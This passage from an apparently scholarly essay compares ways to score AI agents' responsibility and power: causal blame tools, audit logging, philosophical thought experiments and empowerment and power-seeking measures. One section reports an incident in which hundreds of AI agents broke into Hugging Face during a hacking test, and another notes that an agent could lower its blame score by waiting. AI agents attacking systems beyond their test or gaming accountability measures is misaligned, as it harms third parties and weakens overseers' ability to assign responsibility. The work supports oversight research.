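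Counting failures to act brings the score closer to measuring what agents could have prevented. But every agent that could have intervened and didn't has failed to act, so Audita counts only those with a duty to intervene. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was to blame changed in 69.8% of cases. Two agents equally able to stop a robot can therefore get different verdicts if only one had been told to stop it.

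An agent can also follow all its duties and still make a mistake. A version of Audita without the correct answers to the maths problems had an error of 0.159, slightly lower than the 0.170 of the version with them. The version with the answers sometimes blamed a solver for an honest mistake, which the correct scores did not treat as a breach. Du and Chen prove that if honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on an agent's recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

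The simulated accidents also included 300 with no culprit, and Audita blamed nobody in any of them. The language models always named someone, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". In another test, a worker was struck because nobody had sent a required order to halt. Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent it in all 74 cases, while the language models blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the silent agent was on their list of suspects.

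In simulations where the right answer follows from the causal structure, Audita recovered the scores that its theory of responsibility requires with an error of 0.000. This does not show that the theory is correct. On the Who&When logs, where human experts supplied the labels and nobody can rerun the incidents, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%. A language model asked to read the log one step at a time named the right agent in 51.1% of cases and the right step in 30.4%.

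### Can the past be rerun exactly?

Audita's guarantees hold only if the system can rerun events exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. If a company runs a closed model on its own servers, exact replay may be impossible, in which case Audita has to estimate the effect of a cause from repeated runs.

A replay can differ from the original run even with complete control of the software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and continued from each, using a fixed rule instead of a language model to choose actions. Tools in the environment failed at random, so they started each replay with the same random seed as the original run. The replay still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

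The saved states did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position, all 24 replays matched the original run. They also matched when the researchers rebuilt the state by repeating the run from the beginning. Comparing the replays with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same error and so agreed in every case. Comparing outcomes would also have missed it, because the final result of the task never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published method of this kind that reported how often its replays matched the original run.

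The assumption about recorded messages is harder to check, because agents can influence one another through a shared file or a person can give an instruction aloud. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign too much to anyone in 1,200 tests. It can therefore clear an agent only of responsibility for recorded influence, and an agent that exerts most of its power through unrecorded channels could get a score of 0.

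Audita is also practical only for small numbers of possible causes, because it searches every combination of them and each additional cause doubles the work. It takes roughly a second with about eight possible causes. At that rate, it would take more than an hour with twenty.

### Scoring documents instead of agents

*CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the 2015 definition, but it scores the contents of documents rather than the agents that write them. It mainly studies MetaGPT, where agents with roles like those in a software company pass documents to one another before producing a program. It divides the documents' contents into 12 features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the programming language.

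CAM begins with problems that the system solved correctly. A language model puts a plausible mistake into one feature, and the system runs again. If the program still works, CAM tries combinations of up to five features to find the smallest combinations that make the program fail. It allows at most 100 runs per problem.

CAM is one answer to the problem that an agent could have written any text at all. It considers only plausible alternatives, which a language model generates. In a manual check of 100 altered features, 99 fitted the context and contained realistic mistakes. The results still depend on which mistakes the language model produces.

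A feature's score for one problem is

Σ (1/|S|)²,

where S ranges over the smallest failing combinations that include the feature. The final score is the average over all problems. A feature that makes the program fail by itself gets 1, and each pair adds 1/4. Lyu and colleagues square the fraction to give more weight to small combinations, but adding up the combinations can have the opposite effect. A feature that belongs to five failing pairs gets 5/4, more than one that makes the program fail by itself. If we apply the formula to a release that all three reviewers approved, each approval belongs to two pairs and gets 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. This happens to equal its degree of responsibility.

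The problem statement and the data structures ranked among the five most important features for every combination of model and dataset. The programming language usually mattered only together with other features. In 78.8% of the failing combinations that included it, at least one other feature had to change too. The overall rankings were close to those of two human experts, with a rank correlation between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 means the same order).

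Lyu and colleagues then used the rankings to repair failed runs. Improving the three highest-ranked features fixed 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% for three features chosen at random. They also left out the four lowest-ranked features to save computation. This made little difference or helped on most datasets, but reduced the success rate by 9% to 18% on the hardest programming problems.

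CAM averages over many problems, so it resembles a power index more than a judgment about one failure. It estimates which features can make a program fail, including features that have not yet caused a failure. But it doesn't show which agents hold that power, because it uses only the final version of each feature to avoid circular equations and doesn't record which agents changed the feature along the way.

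### Chains of delegation

Before anyone can score agents, the record has to show who was involved. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much of the responsibility chain a log preserves. This chain runs from whatever carried out an action back to the person or agent who started it. For example, agent A might delegate a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to request data from an outside service. If the log records only B's request, it leaves out the add-on and agent A, which started the task.

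Nian and colleagues define two measures:

- Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which one can recover the whole chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links one can recover, counting back from whatever carried out the action.

Suppose a log covers four actions, each with a chain of four links. If we can recover the whole chain for one action and only the first link for the other three, completeness is 1/4 and depth is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75.

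These numbers measure the quality of the record, not anyone's responsibility or power. An agent in the chain may have passed on an instruction that would have arrived anyway, and a supervisor outside the chain may have been able to stop the action. When several agents act together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of who influenced whom. For the release, this network would include all three reviewers, but we would still need one of the other measures to score them.

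Keeping better records does not have to slow agents down much. In tests, a tool that checks and signs each action before it happens added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It reliably recorded which agent carried out the action, but not the full chain behind it. Another method marks the text that each agent writes with a hidden statistical pattern. In groups of four to six agents, it matched about 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all names removed, it identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, though other methods reached at most about 4%. Nian and colleagues developed these tools themselves and have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of any deployed system.

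### Seven hundred participants

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were present and that about 700 joined the attack. These counts can illustrate how the score behaves in a large group, but they are not enough to determine anyone's responsibility.

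Suppose the 700 participants were interchangeable and any m of them would have been enough for the attack to succeed. For one participant to be pivotal, exactly m − 1 others must remain, so 700 − m others have to drop out. Its degree of responsibility is therefore

1/(700 − m + 1) = 1/(701 − m).

| Participants needed (m) | Each participant's score | Sum of all 700 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 | 1 |
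| 350 | 1/351 | about 2 |
| 699 | 1/2 | 350 |
| 700 | 1 | 700 |

We don't know m, and the real participants probably did not all contribute equally. Each participant's score could therefore be almost 0 or the highest possible, even with the same number of participants. The roughly 500 agents that did not join would score 0 in this model, even if some of them could have stopped the attack.

The result also depends on whether we treat the participants as 700 separate agents. Suppose they were all copies of one model, and a different model would not have produced any participants. If we add a variable for the choice of model, changing it removes all 700 participants, so the choice is a but-for cause and scores 1, whatever m is. Each copy's decision to join still scores 1/(701 − m). If a different model would also have produced at least m participants, the choice would not be a but-for cause.

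Sharing a model with the others does not give a copy the power to stop the attack, because the others could still have carried on if it alone had refused. Assuming that they would all have refused too means imagining a different model, much like the backtracking that Ingham and Kolodny reject in the case of the white voters. A developer who could have changed the model before the test did have the power to stop the attack. The score of 1 therefore reflects what the developer could have prevented more than what any copy could have.

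Developers can also choose how many copies of an agent to run. An agent that does a task alone scores 1, but if 700 agents join in and any one of them would have been enough, each scores only 1/700. Audita prevents agents from lowering their scores by splitting their output into more messages, but its scores still depend on which messages it attributes to the same agent. If all 700 copies signed with one key, it would presumably treat them as one agent with a score of 1, whereas it would score them separately if each had its own key.

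## Power that is held but not needed

The main objection to replacing power with causation is that power is an ability, whereas causal claims describe its exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts abilities as one kind of power, and people keep most of their abilities when they aren't using them. A causal score is based on something that happened on a particular occasion, even if that was only a failure to act, so it may leave out an agent whose power wasn't needed then.

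Morriss argued that someone can cause an outcome without having power over it, and can also have power over an outcome without causing it. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) takes up both claims. Suppose a man pulls out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power by doing so. Someone can also ensure an outcome without causing it. Suppose a farmer has a machine that makes rain on dry days. She needs rain today and will switch the machine on if none comes, but it rains naturally. She has ensured that it rains, although the weather caused the rain.

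The wallet is the weaker example. Abizadeh grants that the man had the power to get himself robbed, and an undercover police officer could use the same power to catch the thief. The man just didn't want to be robbed. The farmer's case is harder to answer because she had complete control over the outcome but caused nothing.

Matthew Braham, who co-wrote *Degrees of Causation*, describes a causal reading of power that allows for unused power. On this reading, having the power to do x means being able to cause x, whether or not one does. A president who could cause a tax increase but never makes the appeal still has that power, so the plain version of the objection fails.

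But the farmer can't cause rain today. If she switched the machine on, the natural rain would make the machine redundant. Abizadeh concludes that today she has the power to ensure rain but not to cause it. Braham could reply that she can cause rain on other days, when the sky is clear. This seems right, but then "can cause" covers days unlike today, and a definition of actual cause doesn't specify which of those days to include.

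The concept of power may be worth keeping even if it explains little. March came to doubt that power explains much, and Menge argues that theories based on force, resources or collective acceptance all fail to find a stable causal capacity that could explain many different things. But Morriss lists three reasons besides explanation to ask who has power: to find out how to get what we want, to assign responsibility, and to judge whether a society is well arranged. Someone who wants to stop the next faulty release has the first reason, and he could go to the wrong agent if he relies on a score that overlooks unused power.

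### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry separated power from luck in "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. You have more power the more opposition you can overcome, meaning you are decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among the others.

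In the earlier case, B and C each approve nine releases in ten. If reviewer A wants a release, A's luck is 0.81, the probability that the release goes out without A's approval. A's approval raises that probability by 0.18, which is A's decisiveness. This is also Dahl's M for the vote, so M measures decisiveness in Barry's sense, not power. If B and C became certain to approve, A's decisiveness would fall to 0 and A's luck would rise to 1, but A's vote would still have the same weight under the rule.

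Barry's distinction explains why success is poor evidence of power. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but that only makes it luckier. The political scientist Keith Dowding used the idea to define someone's power as the probability that he gets what he wants if he acts, taken over possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everyone else wants. Power in this sense doesn't change when other people change their minds, although luck and decisiveness do.

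Barry and Dowding both require us to consider opposition that may never arise. A score for one occasion instead starts from the actual votes, and its contingencies serve to establish whether an act contributed to the outcome. We can test how much this difference matters by adding a fourth agent to the three reviewers, all of whom approve.

### An unused veto

Suppose the fourth agent can stop any release. Let V be 1 if it does so and 0 if it does nothing:

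R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2 and V = 0, and otherwise R = 0

The three reviewers approve, the fourth agent does nothing, and the release goes out. If we set V to 1 and change nothing else, there is no release. The agent's inaction is therefore a but-for cause, and Halpern proved that but-for causes are causes on all three versions of the definition. No other variable has to change, so k is 0 and Chockler and Halpern's score is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The 2015 score is also 1, because the cause is a single event and nothing has to be held fixed.

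Reviewer A still scores only 1/2 on both measures after we add the fourth agent. The agent with the unused veto therefore scores higher than any agent that voted for the release. So causal scores can reflect power that no one exercises.

The result depends on treating inaction as a possible cause. Lukes and Haglund see no good reason to exclude failures to act from exercises of power, and give the example of the United States showing its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. But they add that we need a baseline, under which the missing act must have been feasible and one for which we could hold the agent responsible. Without such a baseline, every employee who could have unplugged the release server would also score 1.

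Ranking situations by normality could again leave the veto uncounted. If agents of this kind hardly ever stop a release, the ranking rules out the situation in which this agent does, and the score for its inaction falls from 1 to 0. This would be an unfortunate result for reserve powers, which people often create in the hope that nobody will need them.

### A guarantor that never steps in

Now replace the veto holder with a guarantor, an agent that releases the software itself whenever fewer than two reviewers approve. Let G be 1 if it steps in:

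G = 1 if A + B + C ≤ 1, and otherwise G = 0

R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2 or G = 1, and otherwise R = 0

All three reviewers approve again, so G = 0 and R = 1. The release was certain however they voted. If all three had rejected it, the guarantor would have sent it out.

The guarantor's inaction nevertheless has a degree of responsibility of 0. G = 0 would be a cause only if setting G to 1 prevented the release in some contingency, but setting G to 1 always produces a release. The inaction isn't part of a larger cause on the 2015 version either. Changing votes can stop the release only while G stays at 0, so we can hold G fixed there and leave it out of any minimal cause.

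The reviewers keep a positive score. To calculate A's 2004 score, we change C's vote to reject and hold G at its actual value of 0, so the guarantor does not step in. If A approves, there are two approvals and the release goes out. If A also rejects, there is only one approval and it does not. Changing C's vote adds 1 to k, and holding G at its actual value adds nothing. So k is 1 and A scores 1/2, the same as without the guarantor.

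Under the 2015 version, the cause is a pair of approvals, such as A's and B's. If we change both and hold G at 0, only C's approval is left and the release stops. The number m counts the two events in the cause and the one variable we held fixed, so m is 3 and each reviewer scores 1/3.

In simple votes, the denominator of the score was the size of the smallest group that could have reversed the outcome. That is not true here, because Reviewer A's score is 1/2 but no two reviewers could have stopped the release, and neither could all three. In the 2015 score, the guarantor lowers the reviewers' scores from 1/2 to 1/3, but its own score is still 0.

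The contingency requires the guarantor to do nothing after only one reviewer approves, which contradicts its policy just as a miss by Billy contradicts his perfect aim. We might object to it for that reason, but if we exclude such settings, there is no contingency in which the release fails, so every reviewer and the guarantor would score 0. Nobody would then have caused a release that three agents approved, which is the same result the but-for test gave.

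Barry's terms describe the guarantor better. Suppose it wants the release and each reviewer independently approves nine releases in ten. The probability that at least two approve is 0.972, so the guarantor's luck is 0.972 and its decisiveness is 0.028. If each reviewer approved one release in ten, its luck would be 0.028 and its decisiveness 0.972. The guarantor is the same either way and can overcome any opposition from the reviewers. On Dowding's definition, its power to get a release is 1 in both cases.

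The veto holder can also be in the guarantor's position. Suppose that all three reviewers reject a release and the veto holder does nothing. Using the veto would have made no difference, so the veto holder's inaction scores 0 for the failure to release, although the same inaction scored 1 when the reviewers approved. The veto holder had the same power to ensure that nothing went out both times. Its score changed because this time the reviewers' rejection was enough to block the release.

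### Making the policy a variable

An obvious repair is to score the guarantor's policy instead of its inaction. The policy is what made the release certain, and the guarantor had it all along. Let P be 1 if the guarantor has the policy of stepping in when fewer than two reviewers approve, and 0 if it has a policy of never stepping in. We could leave out the variable for whether it stepped in:

R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2 or P = 1, and otherwise R = 0

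In this model, the policy is a cause. If A and B reject, only C's approval remains, and the release depends on P. Reaching that situation takes two changes, so k is 2 and the policy scores 1/3. On the 2015 version, the cause consists of the policy and two approvals, since changing all three stops the release and changing any two of them does not. Nothing has to be held fixed, so m is 3 and the score is again 1/3. Each reviewer also scores 1/3 by either method, because the release depends on A's vote only after we change the policy and one other vote.

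This model seems promising because it gives the guarantor a positive score. But if we also include whether the guarantor stepped in, the score vanishes:

G = 1 if P = 1 and A + B + C ≤ 1, and otherwise G = 0

R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2 or G = 1, and otherwise R = 0

We can again suppose that A and B reject. Without the policy there is no release, but with it the guarantor steps in and the release goes out. However, the second part of the 2001 definition requires the release to go out even if we reset G to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't. If we instead fix G as part of the contingency, the policy can't affect the release, because it works only through G. So the policy is not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not. On the 2015 version, changing A's and B's votes while holding G at 0 is already enough to stop the release, so no minimal cause includes the policy. The policy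 scores 0 under both definitions, and the reviewers' scores return to 1/2 and 1/3.

| Case, with all three reviewers approving | Fourth agent: 2004 score, 2015 score | Each reviewer: 2004 score, 2015 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unused veto | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Guarantor's inaction | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |
| Guarantor's policy, stepping in left out | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Guarantor's policy, stepping in included | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |

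The model without G gives the more welcome answer, but that alone doesn't justify choosing it. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that when a model seems to give a bad verdict, two different stories often fit it, and adding a variable separates them. The model without G fits both a guarantor that waits to see whether it is needed and one that sends its own release order whatever the reviewers decide. The second guarantor contributes, since its order alone is enough for the release, and so are the reviewers' approvals. If we add a variable for whether the guarantor sent the order, the second guarantor's policy still scores 1/3, while the score for the one that waits falls to 0.

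The two guarantors make the release equally certain. Their scores differ because they secure it in different ways, and an agent that wanted a low score could get one by waiting. This difference may well matter for holding an agent to account after a particular release, but it is irrelevant to finding out who controls releases.

Adding more variables probably won't rescue the policy's score. Halpern shows that adding variables while preserving the relations among the old ones can make something alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one. Under suitable assumptions about normality, however, it can go from being a cause to not being one, but never back. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables matter when they change the pattern of causal paths. Here G adds a path from the votes through the guarantor to the release, much as the variables for the two hits added a path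 between Suzy's rock and Billy's.

We could instead ask what caused the release to be *certain*. The guarantor's policy is a but-for cause of that, because without it two reviewers could have stopped the release. But in Halpern's definition, outcomes must be combinations of statements about the values that variables actually took. "Certain" here means that the release would have gone out even if A and B had rejected it, which is a statement about what would happen after an intervention. We could extend the definition to allow such outcomes, but then we would be asking who caused the reviewers to lack power.

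So the scores register unused power to prevent what happened, and can miss power to secure what would have happened anyway.

Some other measures, such as Baier and colleagues' causal backward responsibility, do better. To avoid this release, the guarantor and two reviewers would all have had to change their strategies. If the four agents join a group in random order, the guarantor makes the group able to avoid the release whenever it joins third or fourth, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Each reviewer gets 1/6. This method assigns responsibility to the guarantor because it never holds the guarantor's inaction fixed while changing the votes. But for the same reason, it can't be used to distinguish Suzy from Billy. The Halpern–Pearl definition can identify actual causes because it holds such facts fixed, but this also makes it miss the guarantor.

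### Frankfurt's intervener

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case to show that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but would rather not interfere. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against the act, Black would make him do it. Jones decides for his own reasons to perform the act, so Black does not interfere. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

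The model has the same form as the guarantor's. Let J be 1 if Jones decides on the act by himself, let I be 1 if Black intervenes, and let D be 1 if Jones does it:

I = 1 if J = 0, and otherwise I = 0

D = 1 if J = 1 or I = 1, and otherwise D = 0

If we hold I at 0 and change Jones's decision, he doesn't perform the act. Nothing else had to change, so his decision has a 2004 score of 1, the same as if Black had not been there. Black's inaction scores 0. This fits Frankfurt's view of Jones. The 2015 score fits less well because it also counts the variable we held fixed, so Jones's score falls from 1 to 1/2 merely because Black was waiting nearby.

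The case is a reason not to repair the scores by excluding contingencies that contradict the story. Black would certainly have intervened if Jones had decided otherwise, so a situation with J = 0 and I = 0 is just as unreasonable as one in which the guarantor breaks its policy. If we excluded it, Jones's decision would no longer be a cause of his own act. The definition correctly counts that decision as a cause because it ignores what Black would have done, which is what gave Black power.

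Frankfurt asked about Jones's responsibility, and a score of 0 for Black may be acceptable for that question. But someone who asks whether Jones was free to refuse, or whom to approach to change what Jones does next time, needs to know about Black. A causal score and a judgment of power can therefore both be right about the same case, as long as nobody uses one in place of the other.

### When others anticipate

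The guarantor's policy had no effect because nobody reacted to it. But many people get their way without acting because others expect them to react badly if they don't. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions". Ingham and Kolodny give an example in which a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union. Nobody does, so he never fires anyone. If the workers would otherwise have voted for the union, his threat is a but-for cause of its defeat and scores 1.

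Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather who doesn't need to threaten anyone. His henchmen guess what he wants and do it, and they kill a police officer who is building a case he hasn't heard about. In one variant, they fear his revenge. In another, he is a figurehead who can't punish anyone, but his men rely on his wishes to coordinate against rival gangs. In a third, he is old and bedridden, and they serve him out of habit. Abizadeh calls this power "elicitory" because the godfather gets these results without doing anything intentionally.

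Causal models can handle such cases if they include the godfather's wishes as a variable. In each variant, his men would have spared the officer if they had understood that he wanted the officer alive, so his wish is a but-for cause and its degree of responsibility is 1. The Halpern–Pearl definition does not require a cause to be an act. But a model built only from a log of orders would leave him out, since he gave no order.

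The godfather's readiness to take revenge is a different variable from his wish, and it may have no effect. Abizadeh points out that the frightened henchmen would obey even if he had no intention of punishing them, as long as they believed that he did. If they would have believed it whether or not he was ready to punish them, his readiness scores 0 and their belief scores 1. The same applies when senators drop a tax bill because they expect a veto. The president's readiness to veto is a but-for cause of the bill's failure if they read him correctly and would have kept the bill had he been willing to sign it, but not if they would have expected a veto whatever he planned.

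Anticipation can also raise the guarantor's score. Suppose A and B dislike the release but approve it because they know the guarantor would override a rejection. Without the guarantor's policy, both would have rejected the release, and C's approval alone would not have been enough for it to go out. The policy is now a but-for cause and scores 1, even in the model that includes whether the guarantor stepped in. The votes and the guarantor's abilities are the same as when the policy scored 0. The only difference is that the reviewers knew about the policy and gave way to it, so a guarantor that kept its policy secret would have had the lower score.

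Abizadeh goes further and argues that people can have power even when their wishes affect nobody. He imagines a small business owner who wants low taxes but can't move away for family reasons. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. If such businesses came to need a better educated workforce, the owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. Since taxes follow this owner's wishes as well, Abizadeh thinks the owner has power over them and is not just lucky.

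We get a different answer if we intervene to change only this owner's wishes, because taxes then stay the same. Taxes follow his wishes only in histories where something changes all the owners' minds together. Ingham and Kolodny reject this kind of backtracking. They compare two newspapers that are both certain to report a scandal. If one had kept quiet, it doesn't follow that the other would have too. Barry and Dowding seem to be right about this owner, who is lucky to have neighbours who want what he wants and are able to leave.

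Dowding extends this idea to capitalists in general, whom he calls "systematically lucky". Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their ordinary business, and that calling this luck leaves out the political choices that gave them their position. The score supports their reply for owners who can leave. Suppose 300 of them would leave if taxes rose, and the prospect of losing any 100 is enough to keep taxes low. One owner's readiness to leave would become pivotal if 200 of the others were unwilling to leave, so it scores 1/201, while the owner who can't leave scores 0.

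## Responsibility scores beside direct measures of an AI agent's power

Responsibility scores can miss power that nobody needed, because they start from what happened. AI researchers have also tried to measure what an agent could do without first asking what it caused. One widely used measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats an agent's actions as signals sent into the future and counts how much of the signal gets through. For an agent in situation s,

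empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state of the world some steps later. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the available actions, with the world's response to each action held fixed. An agent whose actions don't affect the later state has 0 bits. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes, an agent that can freely select any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits.

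Empowerment describes an ability because it is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure counts only the potential flow of information, so the mixture of actions that achieves the maximum need not resemble what the agent actually does.

### Reviewer A and the guarantor in bits

We can compare reviewer A with the guarantor, the fourth agent that sends a release out whenever fewer than two reviewers approve. Let the other reviewers vote by tossing fair coins, let each agent choose before seeing any votes, and let the later state record only whether the release goes out. We also need the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x, which is

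h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

When the guarantor is idle and reviewer A approves, the release needs one more approval and goes out with probability 3/4. If A rejects, it needs both other approvals and goes out with probability 1/4. By symmetry, A's vote carries the most information about the outcome when A approves half the time. The release then goes out half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know A's vote, h(1/4) = 0.81 bits remain, so A's empowerment is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

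The guarantor decides in advance whether to adopt its policy of stepping in. If it adopts the policy, the release is certain; otherwise the release depends on three coins and goes out with probability 1/2. If the guarantor doesn't adopt it with probability q, the release fails with probability q/2. One bit of uncertainty about the release remains when the guarantor doesn't adopt the policy and none when it does, so its choice carries h(q/2) − q bits of information about the release. This is largest when q is 2/5, at 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits.

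So the guarantor has more empowerment than A, although A's degree of responsibility for the actual 3–0 release was 1/2 and the guarantor's was 0.

This ranking depends heavily on the coins. If the reviewers approve more or less often, the same calculation gives:

| How often each other reviewer approves | Reviewer A | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.08 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.19 bits | 0.32 bits |
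| 9 times in 10 | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |

When the reviewers approve nearly everything, A has more empowerment than the guarantor, even though the guarantor can still secure every release and A can secure none. Empowerment here behaves like Barry's decisiveness, and the coins serve the same purpose as in the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

The figures also depend on whether the agents see the votes before choosing. If they did, A and the guarantor could each decide the outcome in half the cases, so both would average 0.5 bits. After seeing three approvals, both would have 0 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) uses "general empowerment" for a figure that averages over situations the agent can't tell apart, and the 0.19 and 0.32 bits are such figures.

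A's figure also assumes that the guarantor stays idle. Once the guarantor adopts its policy, A has 0 bits, and the three reviewers together also have 0 bits. If the later state includes a log of everyone's choices, A and the guarantor each get 1 bit just because the log records their choices. The choice of variables therefore matters here as much as it did for actual causes.

The figures for single agents don't add up to the figure for a group. When the guarantor is idle, A and B each have 0.19 bits alone but 1 bit as a pair, because they can decide the outcome by voting together. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) warns that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

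### Measures that include goals

Empowerment counts outcomes without asking whether anyone would want them. Alexander Turner and colleagues brought in goals when they defined POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their setting, a goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*(s) is the most reward an agent could expect from state s onwards if it pursued R perfectly, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. POWER is an average over a distribution of goals:

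POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets no matter what it does. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

In the release example, if "release" and "no release" are each worth some amount between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, then the better outcome is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3. Reviewer A can get the better outcome with probability 3/4, so A's POWER is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12. The guarantor can ensure the better outcome if that is the release, and otherwise leaves the outcome to the coins, which is worth 1/2 on average. Its POWER is therefore also 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12.

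An onlooker who can't affect the release has a POWER of 1/2, which is most of what the other two have. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER therefore mixes luck with steering, and that someone must supply the distribution of goals. The guarantor would have more POWER than A if most goals favoured releases, and less if most opposed them. Turner (2022), in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also recognises that what optimal agents tend to do seems to depend on our prior beliefs about their goals, and proves some results for any distribution. But those results don't determine which distribution to use when calculating a particular agent's POWER.

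Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of averaging rewards. A goal is a set of states that someone might want to reach. If V(g) is the probability that a person would reach goal g if they pursued it, then

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the possible goals. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, rewards reliability. Two certain outcomes to choose between give 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four outcomes that each have probability 1/2, gives 0.

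The measure was designed for humans, but its formula can be applied to any agent. Take "release" and "no release" as the two goals, and set ζ = 2. A reaches either goal with probability 3/4, which gives log₂(9/16 + 9/16) = 0.17 bits. The guarantor reaches one goal with certainty and the other with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(1 + 1/4) = 0.32 bits. With ζ = 1, both would score 0.58 bits, so the guarantor scores higher only because the measure gives extra weight to reliability.

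| Measure, with the others tossing coins | Reviewer A | Guarantor | Onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.19 bits | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER | 7/12 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| Human-power formula, ζ = 2 | 0.17 bits | 0.32 bits | −1 bit |
| Degree of responsibility for the 3–0 release (2004 score) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Oberman assumes the worst case, so he needs neither a distribution of goals nor guesses about others. He measures a person's power by how much value they can guarantee whatever an AI adviser tells them, separately for each way of valuing the outcomes. If we treat the reviewers as the opponents, the guarantor can guarantee a release and A can guarantee nothing, however often the reviewers approve. I think this best matches the ordinary judgement about the guarantor, and it is close to the ability-based definitions of responsibility. However, it cannot rank some agents. The guarantor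 can guarantee a release and the veto holder can prevent one, so neither has more power until someone decides which outcome matters more.

### What an agent gains by influencing something

An agent may be able to influence something but have no reason to do so. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used causal diagrams that mark the agent's decision and reward to find which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. Under their original definition, an agent has such an incentive if it would get more reward by being able to set the variable to anything it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this definition includes variables the agent cannot feasibly control. For example, an agent that gets more reward in good weather would have an incentive to control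 the weather.

The later definition counts only influence that the agent's decision actually has. An agent following its best policy has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected reward would change when X took the value it would have had after some other decision. The agent's actual decision and its other effects stay in place. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the decision through X to the reward. The calculation is much like the one for the adviser's effect through the engineer, except that it measures the adviser's reward instead of the hours of outage.

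Suppose the adviser earns a reward whenever the engineer releases an update. The path from its recommendation to its reward runs through his decision, so it has a control incentive on that decision. If its developer instead rewards it for predicting a test result that the engineer can't affect, the path and the incentive disappear, though the engineer may still follow its advice just as often. So we can use control incentives to identify where an agent has reason to use its power, but we need another measure of how much power it has.

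The arrows in the diagram also have to be right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that produce identical probabilities under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair represents the incentives correctly. Statistics from an agent's past behaviour are therefore not enough to draw the correct diagram.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Agents that read and write text have too many possible actions and later states to list, so Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate empowerment from logs. For each step in a log, they pick a later moment at random, with nearer moments more likely. They train a neural network to recognise which later text belongs with which earlier text, once with the agent's action included and once without it. They use the improvement from including the action to estimate how much information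 the action carries about the future.

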